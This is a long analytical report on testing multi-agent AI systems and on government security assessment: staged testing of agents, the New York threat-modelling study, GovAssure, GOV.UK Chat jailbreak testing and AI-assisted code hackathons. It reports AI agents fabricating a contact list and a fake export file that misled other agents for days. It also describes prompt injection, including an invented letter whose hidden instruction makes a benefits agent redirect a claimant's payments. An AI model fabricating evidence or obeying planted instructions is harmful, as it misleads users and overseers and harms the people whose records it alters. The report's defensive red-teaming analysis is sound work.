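The 2026 report describes a real case of this kind from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and files. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to look up the list, and Sonnet created an empty file with a name suggesting it was an export of the list. The other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for four days, each spending more than eight hours, while people repeatedly told them that there was no list. A test of o3 alone might have caught the invention, but it would not have shown that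 an empty file could mislead the other agents.

This was one incident in an experiment with models that are now more than a year old, so it is weak evidence of how often such failures happen in offices. But it shows that using models from different companies is not enough to prevent them.

### Testing in four stages

Reid and colleagues propose testing the agents together, in stages that gradually expose the organisation to more harm:

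1. **Simulation and probing.** The real agents act in a simplified virtual environment, such as a model of the retailer's market.
2. **Sandbox.** The agents face realistic conditions but have no connection to live systems.
3. **Pilot.** They do real work on a small scale, with extra controls and closer human oversight.
4. **Full deployment with monitoring.** Staff watch for the known failures and have ways to report new ones.

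The results at each stage should agree with those from the stage before. If they don't, the team should find out why before going further. The extra oversight during the pilot may hide coordination problems that appear once people supervise less closely.

Before deployment, the team tests mainly by simulation, because agents respond to earlier events and may behave differently after several rounds. The team has to repeat each run, since the same starting point can lead to different results, and configure the agents exactly as it will deploy them. Reid and colleagues treat an agent with reworded instructions as, in effect, a different agent, and they would retest any agent after a software update. If one department updates its agent, the other departments' tests of the whole system are therefore out of date too.

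A rare failure could take a very long time to appear, so Reid and colleagues also recommend triggering it through red-teaming. For the manufacturer, testers would insert the false figure of 105,000 units into the sandbox, add up the unnecessary materials, overtime and freight, and time how long a manager takes to trace the problem to its source.

The other failures need different tests. For conformity bias, testers show an agent wrong answers falsely attributed to its peers and count how often it abandons a correct answer. For deficient theory of mind, testers ask each agent to predict what the others will do, then compare the predictions with what happens. For conflicting targets, testers may need to simulate several months of purchasing and track both the company's profit and each agent's performance against its target.

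### The validity of an assessment

These tests are useful only if they are valid, meaning that they measure what the tester intends and support the conclusions people draw from them. Reid and colleagues give validity as much attention as the six failures. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' web page *Risk analysis techniques for governed LLM-based multiagent systems* (2025, updated June 2026) wrongly attributes the failures to a lack of validity. In Reid and colleagues' report, validity is a quality of the tests, and the agents would fail in the same ways even if nobody tested them.

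The report distinguishes five kinds of validity. A test has content validity if it covers the relevant cases, such as agents working under time pressure or with missing information. It has criterion validity if its scores predict real outcomes, and external validity if behaviour in the simulation carries over to the workplace. It has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. Counting messages of agreement would be a poor measure of coordination, for example, because the legal and procurement agents that agreed on a bad contract would get top marks. Consequential validity concerns what will happen if the organisation relies on the test and the test is wrong.

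To allow for the gap between simulation and reality, Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate in simulation by a safety factor. If 2% of simulated runs fail and a team chooses a factor of 5, it should plan for a failure rate of 10%. Reid and colleagues recommend a larger factor when the team has less confidence in the simulation, but give no method for calculating it.

The factor does not help when the simulation produces no failures, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. If a failure occurs in 1% of runs, a team doing 100 runs has a 37% chance of never seeing it (0.99 to the power of 100). Reid and colleagues warn against treating such a result as evidence of safety. The chance of missing rare failures is another reason to cause them deliberately.

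### When no single body governs all the agents

The discussion so far assumes that an organisation can assemble and test all the agents. The 2026 report sorts deployments into three tiers by how much governance the interacting agents share.

| | Singular governance | Federated governance | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who governs** | One organisation | Several organisations under shared rules | Nobody governs the whole |
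| **Who can see what** | The organisation can inspect every agent and log | Each organisation sees its own agents, and a shared monitor may see patterns across them | Each organisation sees its own agents and may not know who runs the others |
| **Who can stop what** | The organisation can stop any agent | Each organisation can stop its own, and the shared body can pause or suspend others if the rules allow | Each organisation can stop only its own |
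| **Main controls** | Fixed formats for handoffs, narrower permissions at each delegation, tests of the whole system | Agreed definitions, joint tests, shared identities and logs, cooling-off periods | Tight limits on the agent, or voluntary standards |

An "organisation" here can be a division or even a team, if it governs its own agents. Even a government department with a single head may therefore belong in the federated tier, because its finance division may have no right to inspect or stop an agent that HR runs.

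An organisation can also change tiers without deciding to. Reid and colleagues warn that a system built to deal with human suppliers or customers becomes part of a larger system as soon as one of them starts using an agent.

Their example of an unauthorised purchase shows that a mistake is harder to reverse when an organisation controls only one of the two agents. A company allows its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. During several days of negotiation with a supplier's agent, a manager realises the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it. The purchasing agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. If both agents belonged to the company, a manager could cancel the order. Here the supplier may already have shipped the goods, and the company has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

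The company could have prevented this on its own by having the agent recheck its authority before committing. Other controls need the supplier or the marketplace to cooperate. Both agents could send a statement of the terms before either commits, and the marketplace could impose a cooling-off period. The parties could also agree in advance on what words such as "authorised" and "deadline" mean, because two agents can fill in the same form correctly but interpret its words differently.

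Investigating an incident afterwards is also harder, because each organisation holds only its own logs. Reid and colleagues propose shared agent identities and a tamper-evident log in which each organisation signs the record of what its agents did. The signature stops an organisation from later giving a different account, though it doesn't prove that the record is true.

Prompt injection can also spread from one organisation's agents to another's. Riegler and Gautam, cited by Reid and colleagues, counted 506 attempted injections in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The figure doesn't show how many agents followed the injected instructions. One proposed control is to apply taint tracing to messages between agents, labelling each message with the source of its contents. This works only if every organisation keeps the labels intact. Another proposed control is a joint red-team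 exercise in which testers compromise one agent and see how far the attack spreads. If its partners refuse to take part, an organisation can build imitations of their agents, but the results will depend on its guesses about how the real ones work.

Some failures benefit the organisations that could stop them. For example, if sellers' pricing agents all learn that undercutting is unprofitable, prices rise at customers' expense. Reid and colleagues therefore want the shared rules to require monitoring, with the marketplace watching for prices that move together.

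In an open environment, nobody sets such rules. An organisation can give its agent few tools and a narrow task, or let it deal only with agents that follow the same voluntary standards. Relying on shared standards requires identity registers and reputation systems that are not yet widely established, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' summary *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026). Those systems could also be attacked, since one malicious agent could register many identities and have them vouch for one another. In *When AI agents interact*, Solomon (2026) advises organisations whose agents connect to anonymous parties to assume that an attack may come and to limit what the agent can reach inside the organisation. For most public bodies, restricting the agent in this way is the only realistic choice at present.

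### Use on real deployments

Neither report describes a trial of its framework on a real deployment, and nobody seems to have published one since, so we don't know whether an organisation that follows the four stages finds more failures, or whether the proposed controls reduce harm. Reid and colleagues say only that their controls could in principle address each failure, and they leave the organisation to choose which to use. In the AI Village case, they suggest that labels showing who created each file and on what evidence would have helped, but nobody reran the incident with labels. The operator banned o3 after it had spread false information for months.

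The frameworks have had few trials partly because there have been few systems to try them on. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026 and found that few had deliberately built systems of connected agents. The researchers had not yet seen an organisation intentionally link agents across several business functions through explicit protocols. They also report that many agent projects never get beyond experiments, because risk assessors won't approve a system when nobody can list everything it might do. Companies often keep quiet about failures to protect their reputations.

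However, agents from different departments can already interact by accident when assistants working for different people read and edit the same documents, calendars and code. The false contact list spread in much the same way, through a shared folder.

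## New York City's trial of threat modelling

An older kind of threat modelling has been tested in the field, unlike the Singaporean and Australian methods, though at an organisation with no AI agents. In *The Battle for New York*, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues (2018) describe teaching it to staff at New York City Cyber Command (NYC3) in 2017 and then examining four months of the city's security records. They believed this was the largest workplace evaluation of threat modelling up to that time.

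NYC3 defends the computer systems of 143 city departments, agencies and offices with more than 300,000 employees. Before the study, it relied mainly on vendors' security products and on meeting city and industry guidelines. When the researchers asked which guidelines staff used to assess the city's security, 13 of the 25 participants weren't sure which applied.

### Centre-of-gravity analysis

The researchers had time to teach only one method and chose centre-of-gravity analysis, which comes from 19th-century military strategy. The analyst finds the one asset that everything else depends on, then works out what could disable it. In the instructor's first example, the Galactic Empire from *Star Wars* depends on the Death Star, which has an exposed exhaust port.

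A security analyst, whom the researchers call P17, applied the method to his own job:

| Step | P17's answer |
|---|---|
| State the objective | Defend the city's workstations and respond to threats |
| List the assets that serve it | Tools that inspect network traffic, monitor workstations and collect logs |
| Choose the centre of gravity | The monitoring software on the workstations |
| List its critical capabilities | Blocking intrusions, sending alerts, isolating infected machines |
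| List what each capability requires | For blocking intrusions, up-to-date descriptions of known threats |
| Ask what would make a requirement fail | Corrupted threat descriptions |
| Ask who or what could cause that | Someone who can tamper with the vendor's updates |
| Ask what they would need | Physical or remote access to the update mechanism |
| Plan a defence | Verify each update before installing it |

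The analyst separates capabilities from requirements by asking whether the centre of gravity *does* the thing (a capability) or *uses* it (a requirement). Accidents count as well as attacks, so the list can include both a badly trained colleague and a foreign government. The method works backwards from something the organisation can't do without, whereas taint tracing works forward from untrusted data.

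### The participants and their training

Of the 28 people recruited, 25 completed the study, and these 25 made up 37% of NYC3's workforce. Eighteen were technicians, such as network administrators and security engineers, and the rest worked in leadership, policy compliance or administrative support. The 25 participants had nearly 15 years' experience on average, but none had applied a threat-modelling framework before.

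Each participant filled in a survey, took a one-hour class, and then spent an hour alone with a researcher applying the method to their own work. The researcher could repeat a participant's earlier answers but not suggest new ideas. Participants filled in a second survey immediately afterwards and a third 30 days after the researchers left. After 120 days, the researchers examined incident reports and system logs.

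### Confidence and the quality of the plans

Participants rated their own ability at four tasks before and after the training. Their average ratings rose by 30% for mitigating threats, 20% for responding to incidents, 19% for identifying threats and 9% for monitoring important assets. The first three increases were statistically significant. After 30 days the averages had slipped slightly, and Stevens and colleagues report only the gain in mitigating threats as still significant compared with the first survey, with a p-value of 0.049 against the usual cut-off of 0.05.

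The plans matter more than participants' confidence, which is easy to raise. Participants took 37 minutes on average to complete the analysis and write a defence plan. Two NYC3 leaders then scored the anonymised results, and rejected a fake entry the researchers had included as a check. They judged 24 of the 25 plans at least "somewhat likely" to stop the threats identified, though they rated eight of those only "somewhat likely". They considered 16 plans detailed enough to carry out immediately. One of the others proposed "Better change control" and better rollback procedures without saying what either would involve.

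The plans contained 147 proposals. The paper's introduction describes 64% of them as new, but the detailed results count only 33% as new and another 31% as improvements to existing defences. The city already had the remaining 36% in place. These percentages are based on participants' assessments of their own proposals.

### What NYC3 adopted

After 30 days, 21 participants said they had implemented at least one of their proposals, and 20 said they used ideas from threat modelling in their routine work. Of the five who didn't, four were too busy and one wanted more training. A week after the individual sessions, six participants had turned a wall of the main meeting room into a board of "urgent priorities", which leaders later moved into project-management software.

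By day 120, NYC3 had acted on eight kinds of proposal. It audited staff access every month, because people who changed jobs had kept permissions they no longer needed. It required two people for any change to the lists controlling network access, and it verified vendors' updates, as P17 had suggested. For two of the eight, physical access to network equipment and the protection of very old systems, the paper reports only that NYC3 was working with other organisations.

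Stevens and colleagues had the records to measure three of the new defences. The first was multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password. NYC3 tried it on 80 accounts. Over 120 days, attackers abroad tried to take over seven privileged accounts (those with unusually wide powers). Five attempts failed at the second proof, and two failed because too many wrong passwords locked the account. Those five are the study's best evidence that the new defences prevented harm, since the attackers had presumably got past the password and these accounts had no second check before the training.

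The second defence was 1,331 new sensors on computers that NYC3 had not been monitoring. They detected 541 intrusion attempts, of which NYC3 labelled 59 critical and 135 high in severity. The abstract describes the attempts as blocked, while the detailed results describe staff verifying and responding to them. NYC3's lead engineer for the sensors said that all 541 could have led to a successful attack or a loss of service, but not that they would have. The count may include attempts to reinfect computers that attackers had infected before the sensors were installed, and there is no earlier figure to compare it with.

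The third was a bug bounty, in which an organisation invites outsiders to look for flaws. An employee's threat model had led to the bounty. In 24 hours, 17 outside security researchers found three previously unknown flaws in a public web server. NYC3 repaired them and then authorised a permanent programme.

### Would NYC3 have done this anyway?

Stevens and colleagues conclude that threat modelling made NYC3 more secure, and they titled a follow-up article *Applied Digital Threat Modeling: It Works* (2019). They give two main reasons. First, NYC3 put the new defences in "blind spots", places it had not protected in that way before, so each attack stopped there can be credited to a particular defence. Second, many of the measures were basic, but NYC3 had not adopted them despite years of following official standards.

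The first reason connects the defences to the attacks they met, and it is fairly convincing. The connection between the training and the defences is weaker because the study had no control group, so we can't tell how many of these measures NYC3 would have adopted during the same months without the training. Stevens and colleagues say that working inside a live operation ruled out a comparative experiment.

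NYC3 had several other reasons to adopt the new defences. It took over from the city's previous cybersecurity division midway through the study, and new organisations often review their defences. The NotPetya attack, which spread through a software update, happened in the same year, and the paper cites it when explaining why NYC3 began to verify updates. Leaders had also told staff in the recruitment email that they would apply the findings directly to the city's defences, and the study gave an employee who had worried for years about old permissions an hour to explain the problem. Some of the benefit may have come from this attention rather than from centre-of-gravity analysis.

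The comprehension test supports this suspicion. After 30 days, only 13 of the 25 participants could pick out a critical capability from three options, and about eight would have done so by guessing. The overall score was higher, at 78%, and people can use a method well after forgetting its vocabulary. But if nearly half the participants couldn't identify one of the method's central concepts, its details may not explain much of the improvement.

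Most of the people who judged the results had a stake in them. The two leaders who scored the plans worked for NYC3, as did the analyst who verified the incidents and one of the paper's authors. The vendor that supplied a security service to NYC3 confirmed the severity of the intrusions. Stevens and colleagues acknowledge that more independent judges for the plans would have been better, but say that confidentiality and the leaders' limited time made this impractical. They also warn that keen employees were more likely to volunteer, and that participants may have given answers they thought the researchers wanted.

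A stronger trial could have trained a random half of the staff first, while the other half spent the same two hours listing security problems without a method. Both groups' proposals would have gone to the same managers.

The study did better than most on the four levels of evidence, since NYC3 found weaknesses, fixed several, and saw some of the fixes stop real attackers. But nobody compared the city's losses or successful break-ins before and after the training, or with those of a similar city. The exercise probably brought forward some useful defences. No one has shown that threat modelling reduced harm overall in New York or, apparently, anywhere else.

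### Missed threats and false threats

The New York judges assessed the threats that participants wrote down. They had no list of the threats that participants should have found, so the study can't show how many threats participants missed. In classroom studies of STRIDE, researchers can measure this because they work out the applicable threats in advance or mark each team's work against its own diagram.

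*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, is the student study of STRIDE mentioned earlier. It had 57 participants over three years. In the first two years, the average team reported 21 correct threats and 5 wrong ones, and overlooked 39. The third-year teams analysed a version of the system with some security built in and did no better.

*Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* (Tuma and Scandariato, 2018) reports a controlled experiment with 110 students on a home-monitoring system. Half the teams checked each component separately, and the others checked pairs of components that exchange data. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) reports a repeat of the experiment with 45 students.

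| Study | Average share of reported threats that were correct | Average share of applicable threats found |
|---|---|---|
| Scandariato and colleagues, first two years | 81% | 36% |
| Scandariato and colleagues, third year | 76% | 31% |
| Tuma and Scandariato, separate components | about 60% | 62% |
| Tuma and Scandariato, pairs of components | about 60% | 49% |
| Mbaka and Tuma, separate components | 40% | not measured |
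| Mbaka and Tuma, pairs of components | 43% | not measured |

The scores in the last two rows are low partly because Mbaka and Tuma counted a threat as false if the team didn't properly describe it. One team produced 63 false threats.

These figures and New York's 24 passing plans out of 25 were scored differently, so comparing them doesn't show that professionals are far better than students. A student lost marks for putting a real threat in the wrong category, while a New York plan passed if two managers thought it somewhat likely to work. The managers could pass every plan even if all 25 employees had missed the same danger. Experience probably helps, though. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), a case study with industrial practitioners, also reports very high accuracy and notes the similarity to New York.

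Scandariato and colleagues also had the impression that their students didn't realise how much they had overlooked. This is a reason to be cautious about the rise in confidence in New York, because someone who finds five real threats and misses ten may feel much more capable than before.

None of these classroom studies had a group that worked without a method. We can use them to estimate how complete a STRIDE analysis is likely to be, but not to judge whether a group using STRIDE finds more threats than a group of thoughtful people using no method.

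### What could carry over to AI agents

The organisational results seem the most likely to carry over to AI agents. Staff learned enough in two hours to write usable plans, and found neglected basics that an organisation with agents also needs to get right. An agent can accumulate unnecessary permissions just as an employee can, so a monthly audit would suit both. The two-person rule could cover changes to an agent's instructions. P16, an administrator with no technical role, used the method to see the danger in a wiki and a shared drive that were open to everyone, the same weakness the attacker relied on in the HR chatbot example.

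The trial's counts of blocked attacks can't be carried over to AI agents. Multi-factor authentication stops someone pretending to be an employee, but an attacker using prompt injection doesn't have to log in, because the agent is already logged in. P17's software looked for known signs of an attack, so it could miss a malicious instruction, which can be reworded indefinitely.

The method may also fit agents badly. Sixteen of the 18 technicians chose a digital security tool as their centre of gravity, while most of the support staff chose something like relationships, funding or policies. If finance and legal did the same for the procurement agent, finance might choose the payment system and legal the contract repository, and nobody would examine the path between them. The study didn't test whether working together would solve this, because participants analysed their jobs individually and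 all of them worked with NYC3. One participant who disliked the method complained that part of what he had to defend was in the cloud, in another "castle somewhere out there", and a customer that buys its agent from a vendor has the same difficulty.

No comparable field study of AI agents seems to have appeared by October 2026. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) comes closer than most. It presents a threat-modelling method and applies it to a personal agent running on software called OpenClaw, estimating how far restricting the agent's network connections and access would limit the damage from a successful prompt injection. The estimate is useful for choosing controls, but it covers one deployment, and the researchers did not follow an organisation to see whether it suffered fewer attacks. The survey *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) selected research on attacks,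 weaknesses in agents' components, risks from interactions, and classifications of threats. Its criteria did not require studies to measure what happened after anyone used a threat model.

Companies may have run trials that they haven't published. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (Le, 2026) describes an early paper on why security research inside firms was so scarce. That paper's main result was that its own attempt to collect data failed, because firms considered the subject too sensitive. NYC3 let researchers see its logs, but they still had to leave out details that might have helped an attacker.

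## How the UK government assesses its systems and tests its AI services

The New York study covered one cyber agency, which chose what researchers could publish. The UK government has released results for dozens of departments, and an independent auditor has examined some of them. However, its three main exercises had different subjects. GovAssure reviews the security of departments' most important IT systems. Another exercise tested GOV.UK Chat, an AI service that answers the public's questions. The third, a series of hackathons in 2026, used AI to look for flaws in government software. None of them tested an AI agent, though each is relevant to whether a department could deploy one safely.

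### How GovAssure works

Until 2023, the Government Security Group, the Cabinet Office team that sets departments' security standards, asked departments each year to rate themselves against a list of minimum measures, and nobody outside the departments checked their answers. From these ratings, the group estimated in 2022 that 25% of government organisations met the minimum. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending auditor, described the data as limited and subjective in *Government cyber resilience* (2025).

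GovAssure replaced the self-ratings in April 2023. It has five stages:

1. The department describes its mission, its essential services, the threats it faces and how much risk it will accept.
2. It identifies the critical IT systems behind those services and chooses which to assess. The Security Group agrees with the department whether each system must meet a "baseline" or an "enhanced" set of outcomes, drawn from a framework by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).
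3. The department assesses each chosen system and gathers evidence.
4. An independent assessor reviews the assessment and the evidence.
5. The assessor recommends improvements, and the Security Group and the department agree a "targeted improvement plan".

The first two stages of GovAssure resemble the start of a threat map, because the department has to work out which systems its services depend on. But none of the five stages involves attacking a system, so GovAssure is closer to an audit than to red-teaming.

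In the first year, 35 organisations assessed 72 systems, and independent assessors reviewed 58 of them. The assessors found low maturity across departments in several basic controls, including asset management (knowing what systems and equipment you have), protective monitoring (watching for signs of an attack) and response planning. In April 2024 the Security Group told ministers that the cyber resilience risk to government was "extremely high".

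All three weaknesses would matter to a department deploying an agent. If the department doesn't know what systems it has, it can't list what the agent can reach. If monitoring is poor, nobody will notice an attacker's failed attempts. Without a response plan, staff may not know who has the authority to switch the agent off.

The National Audit Office also reports that departments largely overestimated their own resilience, and that weaker departments were particularly likely to do so. Teams that score their own threat maps could make the same mistake. In the procurement example, the departments gave their remaining risk a likelihood of 1 after adding controls, when it should have been 3, and they had no outside reviewer to correct the score.

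Departments chose the 72 systems, so the sample was not representative. Most organisations assessed between one and three. The Security Group hasn't tried to establish how many critical systems the government has, but it believes the 72 are a small proportion of them.

GovAssure also excludes "legacy" systems, which are old and often the hardest to protect, because many of the recommended controls wouldn't apply to them. Departments reported at least 228 legacy systems in March 2024, and 63 of them had a red rating for the likelihood and impact of something going wrong. When criminals attacked the British Library in October 2023, its old network design let them reach more systems than a modern one would have. An AI agent could create a similar problem if a department connected it to an old records system, as it might do because staff find the system slow to search. No GovAssure assessor would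 have examined that system.

### What departments have fixed since

The Security Group had agreed improvement plans with departments by August 2024, but by that November it hadn't asked for progress reports because it wanted to give departments more time. Departments couldn't confirm funding for the plans until the government finished its 2025 Spending Review, and some had already cut their security programmes to pay for other priorities. About a third of central government's cyber security posts were also empty or filled by temporary staff in 2023–24.

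More recent public statements don't show how much departments repaired. In *Government Departments*, a minister's answer to a parliamentary question, Murray (2025) says GovAssure has "dramatically improved our understanding" of resilience across government, but concedes that resilience is poorer than previously thought. The National Audit Office warns in *Cyber security and resilience* (2025), a guide for audit committees published the same month, that significant gaps persist in critical areas. The government does not appear to have published how many gaps departments have closed.

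GovAssure provides good evidence that weaknesses existed, and better evidence than the self-ratings did. The public evidence on fixes consists mostly of plans. The scheme runs every year, so a second review of the same system could check whether its weaknesses were fixed, but before-and-after results for individual systems don't seem to be public.

It is even harder to tell whether harm fell. The National Audit Office found no public data on the number and severity of cyber attacks on central government. Its closest figure is the number of cyber incidents that central government reported to the data protection regulator, which rose from 65 in the year to June 2023 to as many as 114 in the year to June 2024. The rise could reflect more attacks or departments getting better at noticing and reporting them.

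Officials in contract management, procurement and policy do not always consider how their work affects cyber security, and some departments have been reluctant to tell others about their incidents. A threat map of an agent shared between departments would need to involve these officials and should draw on these incidents.

### The attacks on GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat answers questions on topics such as tax, benefits and visas, using only guidance published on the government's website. The Government Digital Service (GDS) built it and tested it before the first public pilot in November 2024. The tests included jailbreaking, which means manipulating a model into producing inappropriate or harmful content. GDS's *GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that internal testing did produce such content. GDS then strengthened the service's guardrails, which detect and block potentially harmful output.

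GDS had help from the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, a government team that builds AI tools, and from the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. GDS says these specialists helped it follow best practice and keep ahead of common attacks. It doesn't say whether they attacked the service themselves, so we can't be sure this was a joint red-team exercise. It also doesn't say how many weaknesses the testers found or which attacks worked, but it did warn users that jailbreaking was still possible.

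The two pilots were much larger. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a web version. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions through the GOV.UK app over four weeks. Users tried to jailbreak the service 508 times across both pilots, and the guardrails stopped every attempt, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

This is encouraging because it suggests the guardrails coped with the attacks that curious members of the public were likely to try. But it can't rule out a low rate of success. Even if one attempt in a thousand worked, the chance of seeing no successes in 508 attempts would be about 60%. Skilled attackers with a few weeks to spend might also do better than these users, who had signed up to ask about childcare.

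The count may be incomplete. GDS doesn't explain how it identified the attempts, and if it relied on the guardrails to flag them, it could have missed attacks that got past the guardrails. GDS staff read many of the conversations, but not all. In the web pilot, they reviewed and scored 1,084 pairs of questions and answers.

For most users, a wrong answer is probably a greater danger than a jailbreak. GDS reports that accuracy rose from 76% in its earliest benchmark to 90%. It counts an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards for published guidance, and many of the answers that failed were correct on part of the question. Still, someone could lose money by acting on an answer that leaves out a condition for claiming a benefit.

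Measured against the four levels of evidence, GDS found weaknesses and strengthened its defences. The pilots then partly retested those defences, but users chose their own attacks and GDS hasn't said whether anyone repeated the attacks that had worked in 2024. There is no comparison that could show whether harm fell.

Changes to the service could also make the result out of date. GDS built GOV.UK Chat so that it can switch to newer models. GDS is also considering showing users the start of an answer while the model is still writing the rest. It says this would require redesigning some of the guardrails, so somebody would need to red-team the new version.

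### What a question-answering service leaves untested

GOV.UK Chat lacks most of the features that make an agent dangerous. It draws its answers from pages that the government wrote, so an attacker attempting indirect prompt injection would first have to get hidden instructions published on GOV.UK. It has no access to users' personal information and can't make payments or change records. A successful jailbreak would produce embarrassing text, seen mostly by the person responsible for it.

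As an invented example, suppose GDS turned the service into an agent that could read documents for people and update their benefit claims. A fraudster posts a claimant an official-looking letter, and the claimant uploads a scan and asks what it means. The small print contains an instruction to replace the bank details on the claim with the fraudster's, and the agent follows it, using its own permission to edit the record. The agent also explains the letter accurately to the claimant, whose next payment goes to the fraudster.

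Nothing here should trigger guardrails against offensive content, because a request to change bank details is routine for a benefits department. We can therefore learn almost nothing about this attack from the 508 attempts. To test for it, a red team would have to plant instructions in documents, then check both the agent's replies and what happened to the claim. It would also need to know whether the benefits department phones claimants before changing their details, which GDS couldn't find out by testing its own software.

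For the same reason, the pilots did not test other agent risks. GOV.UK Chat had no excess permissions, no sub-agents that might pass on a request without its restrictions, and no way to add a false entry to a record that another department trusts.

GDS wants to transfer users to departments' customer support within the same chat when they need it, and is experimenting with agents that act on a user's behalf. The AI Security Institute tests agents separately. A department can't use a safe pilot of GOV.UK Chat as evidence that an agent built on it would be safe.

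### Hackathons that used AI to search government code

In the third exercise, the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, ran weekly hackathons in which teams used frontier AI models to test government software for flaws. Its June 2026 case study, *When AI Leaves the Lab*, describes a month's work with nine government organisations.

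The teams searched only public code. The UK government encourages departments to publish their source code, and this code had already been through checks before publication, so teams could give it to an AI company's model with little further review. Specialists from the NCSC and the AI Security Institute helped, but the organisers let each team build its own tools. The case study describes three approaches:

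- One team passed each repository (a store of code for a project) through six AI stages, which it called triage, validator, auditor, tracer, judge and summary. Each stage challenged the one before. In one case the AI downgraded a finding after establishing that a backup mechanism was in place.
- Another team ran ordinary scanning software first and gave the results to a model as leads. The model read the code, tried to combine separate flaws into a path that an attacker could follow, and then checked whether each finding was viable.
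- A third organisation turned an audit of hundreds of its services into five sets of reusable instructions for Anthropic's Claude, so that different staff could check different repositories in the same way.

Together the participants recorded 407 findings. The most serious could have let an attacker bypass a login, expose data or run code on a government machine.

One of these flaws was in a repository that supported an important digital service. The repository used GitHub Actions to run tasks automatically, and anyone could start one of these tasks by posting a comment with a particular structure on a proposed change. The task copied text from the comment into its deployment settings, and a later step executed that text as a command. GitHub's protections for changes proposed by unknown contributors didn't apply because the trigger was a comment. An outsider could have executed commands on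 the machine that ran the task, and perhaps stolen its access token and used it to approve changes to the code.

Taint tracing is used to find this kind of path. The attack did not need a language model, and the flaw is easier to fix than prompt injection because developers can stop the software from executing comments.

### How many findings were real, and how many were fixed

The case study describes validation in most detail for the six-stage team, where a team member checked every line, confirmed that the flaw was exposed and dealt with false positives. The Coordination Centre doesn't say how many candidates the teams rejected, or whether people checked all 407 findings equally closely. Some of the 407 were already known, and other safeguards had reduced the risk from them.

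False alarms are a common problem with this method. When the AI Security Institute used models to search its own systems, having them read source code produced the most reports of serious flaws but also the most false alarms. Several models went on to exploit critical flaws in the institute's live systems, which is much stronger proof that a flaw is real than a report alone. The institute has since fixed those flaws.

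The models cost £13,000 to run, or about £32 per finding. This excludes staff, who may well have cost more, because the Coordination Centre found that AI produces candidate findings far faster than people can check them. The organisers also claim that the models traced flaws between services, which they say traditional scanners can't do. This is plausible, but they haven't published how many of the 407 findings traditional scanners would have made alone. One team started from scanner results, so the overlap could be large.

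The Coordination Centre reports that departments fixed all the critical weaknesses, and it found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407. It also says departments patched the critical and high-risk flaws that they judged exploitable. Its lessons include a reminder that finding weaknesses isn't the same as fixing them, but it gives no total for fixes and doesn't mention a retest. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* nevertheless opens by claiming that the government had "discovered and patched hundreds".

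So the exercise reached the second level of evidence for the worst flaws. For the rest, the published evidence mostly stops at the first.

The UK government's *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector* advises teams to keep publishing code by default and to close it only where publication would create a specific and credible route to harm. It argues that teams shouldn't rely on hidden code as their main protection. I think that's right as a general rule, but it makes fixing flaws quickly more important, because attackers can run similar searches on public code and exploit any flaws that remain.

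### Three figures that are easy to confuse

Ministers and journalists often mention the hackathons alongside two other results, and the numbers have started to run together.

| | Hackathons | Two AI pilots | Vulnerability Monitoring Service |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Headline figure** | 407 findings | More than 1,000 vulnerabilities, later 1,352 | Fixing time down from 50 days to 8 |
| **What it measures** | Flaws that teams recorded in public code | Flaws in 548 code repositories | Median time to fix a domain-related flaw after an alert |
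| **Coverage** | Nine organisations | 18 departments | 6,000 public bodies |
| **Reported repairs** | All critical flaws, with no total | All critical flaws, with conflicting claims about the rest | About 400 flaws of all kinds each month |

The second figure comes from an announcement on 12 October 2026. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that two pilots helped "identify and fix over a thousand potential cyber vulnerabilities". Moise's *1.300 de breșe de securitate, identificate cu ajutorul AI, în Marea Britanie* (2026) cites parliamentary documents that put the total at 1,352. The 407 hackathon findings may be part of that total, because the Coordination Centre had planned a second phase with more departments. Nobody seems to have confirmed this, so adding the two numbers could count the same flaws twice.

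Accounts of the repairs also differ. The October announcement could be read to mean that departments had fixed all of the thousand or more flaws. In December, a government spokesperson made a narrower claim about the programme, known as Project Dromos. CNA's *UK says AI trial found more than 1,300 security flaws* quotes the spokesperson as saying that departments had fixed all the critical weaknesses. The narrower claim is safer to rely on.

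The third figure comes from the Vulnerability Monitoring Service, not the hackathons. The service continuously scans public bodies' internet-facing systems, alerts the organisation when it finds a flaw, and tracks the flaw until someone fixes it. The fall from 50 days to eight applies only to flaws in the domain name system, which turns website names into the numbers computers use to find them. For other flaws, the median fix time fell from 53 days to 32, according to the UK government's *Government cuts cyber-attack fix times by 84% and launches new profession* (February 2026).

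According to the same press release, a domain flaw could once "go unnoticed for nearly 2 months". But its notes show that the figure is measured from when the organisation receives the alert, so it excludes the time before the scanner detects the flaw. By October, according to Infosecurity Magazine, the AI minister was telling an audience that the service had cut the time to fix "identified weaknesses" from 50 days to eight. The minister didn't mention that this applied only to domains.

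Even with those limits, the monitoring service provides the best evidence in this group that flaws get fixed, because it tracks each one until it is resolved and measures how long that takes. Repeated scanning should also catch a flaw that comes back, although the government hasn't published how often that happens. A department with an agent would still need other checks, because the service scans systems from the internet and wouldn't detect that an agent inside the department has permission to edit every supplier's bank details.

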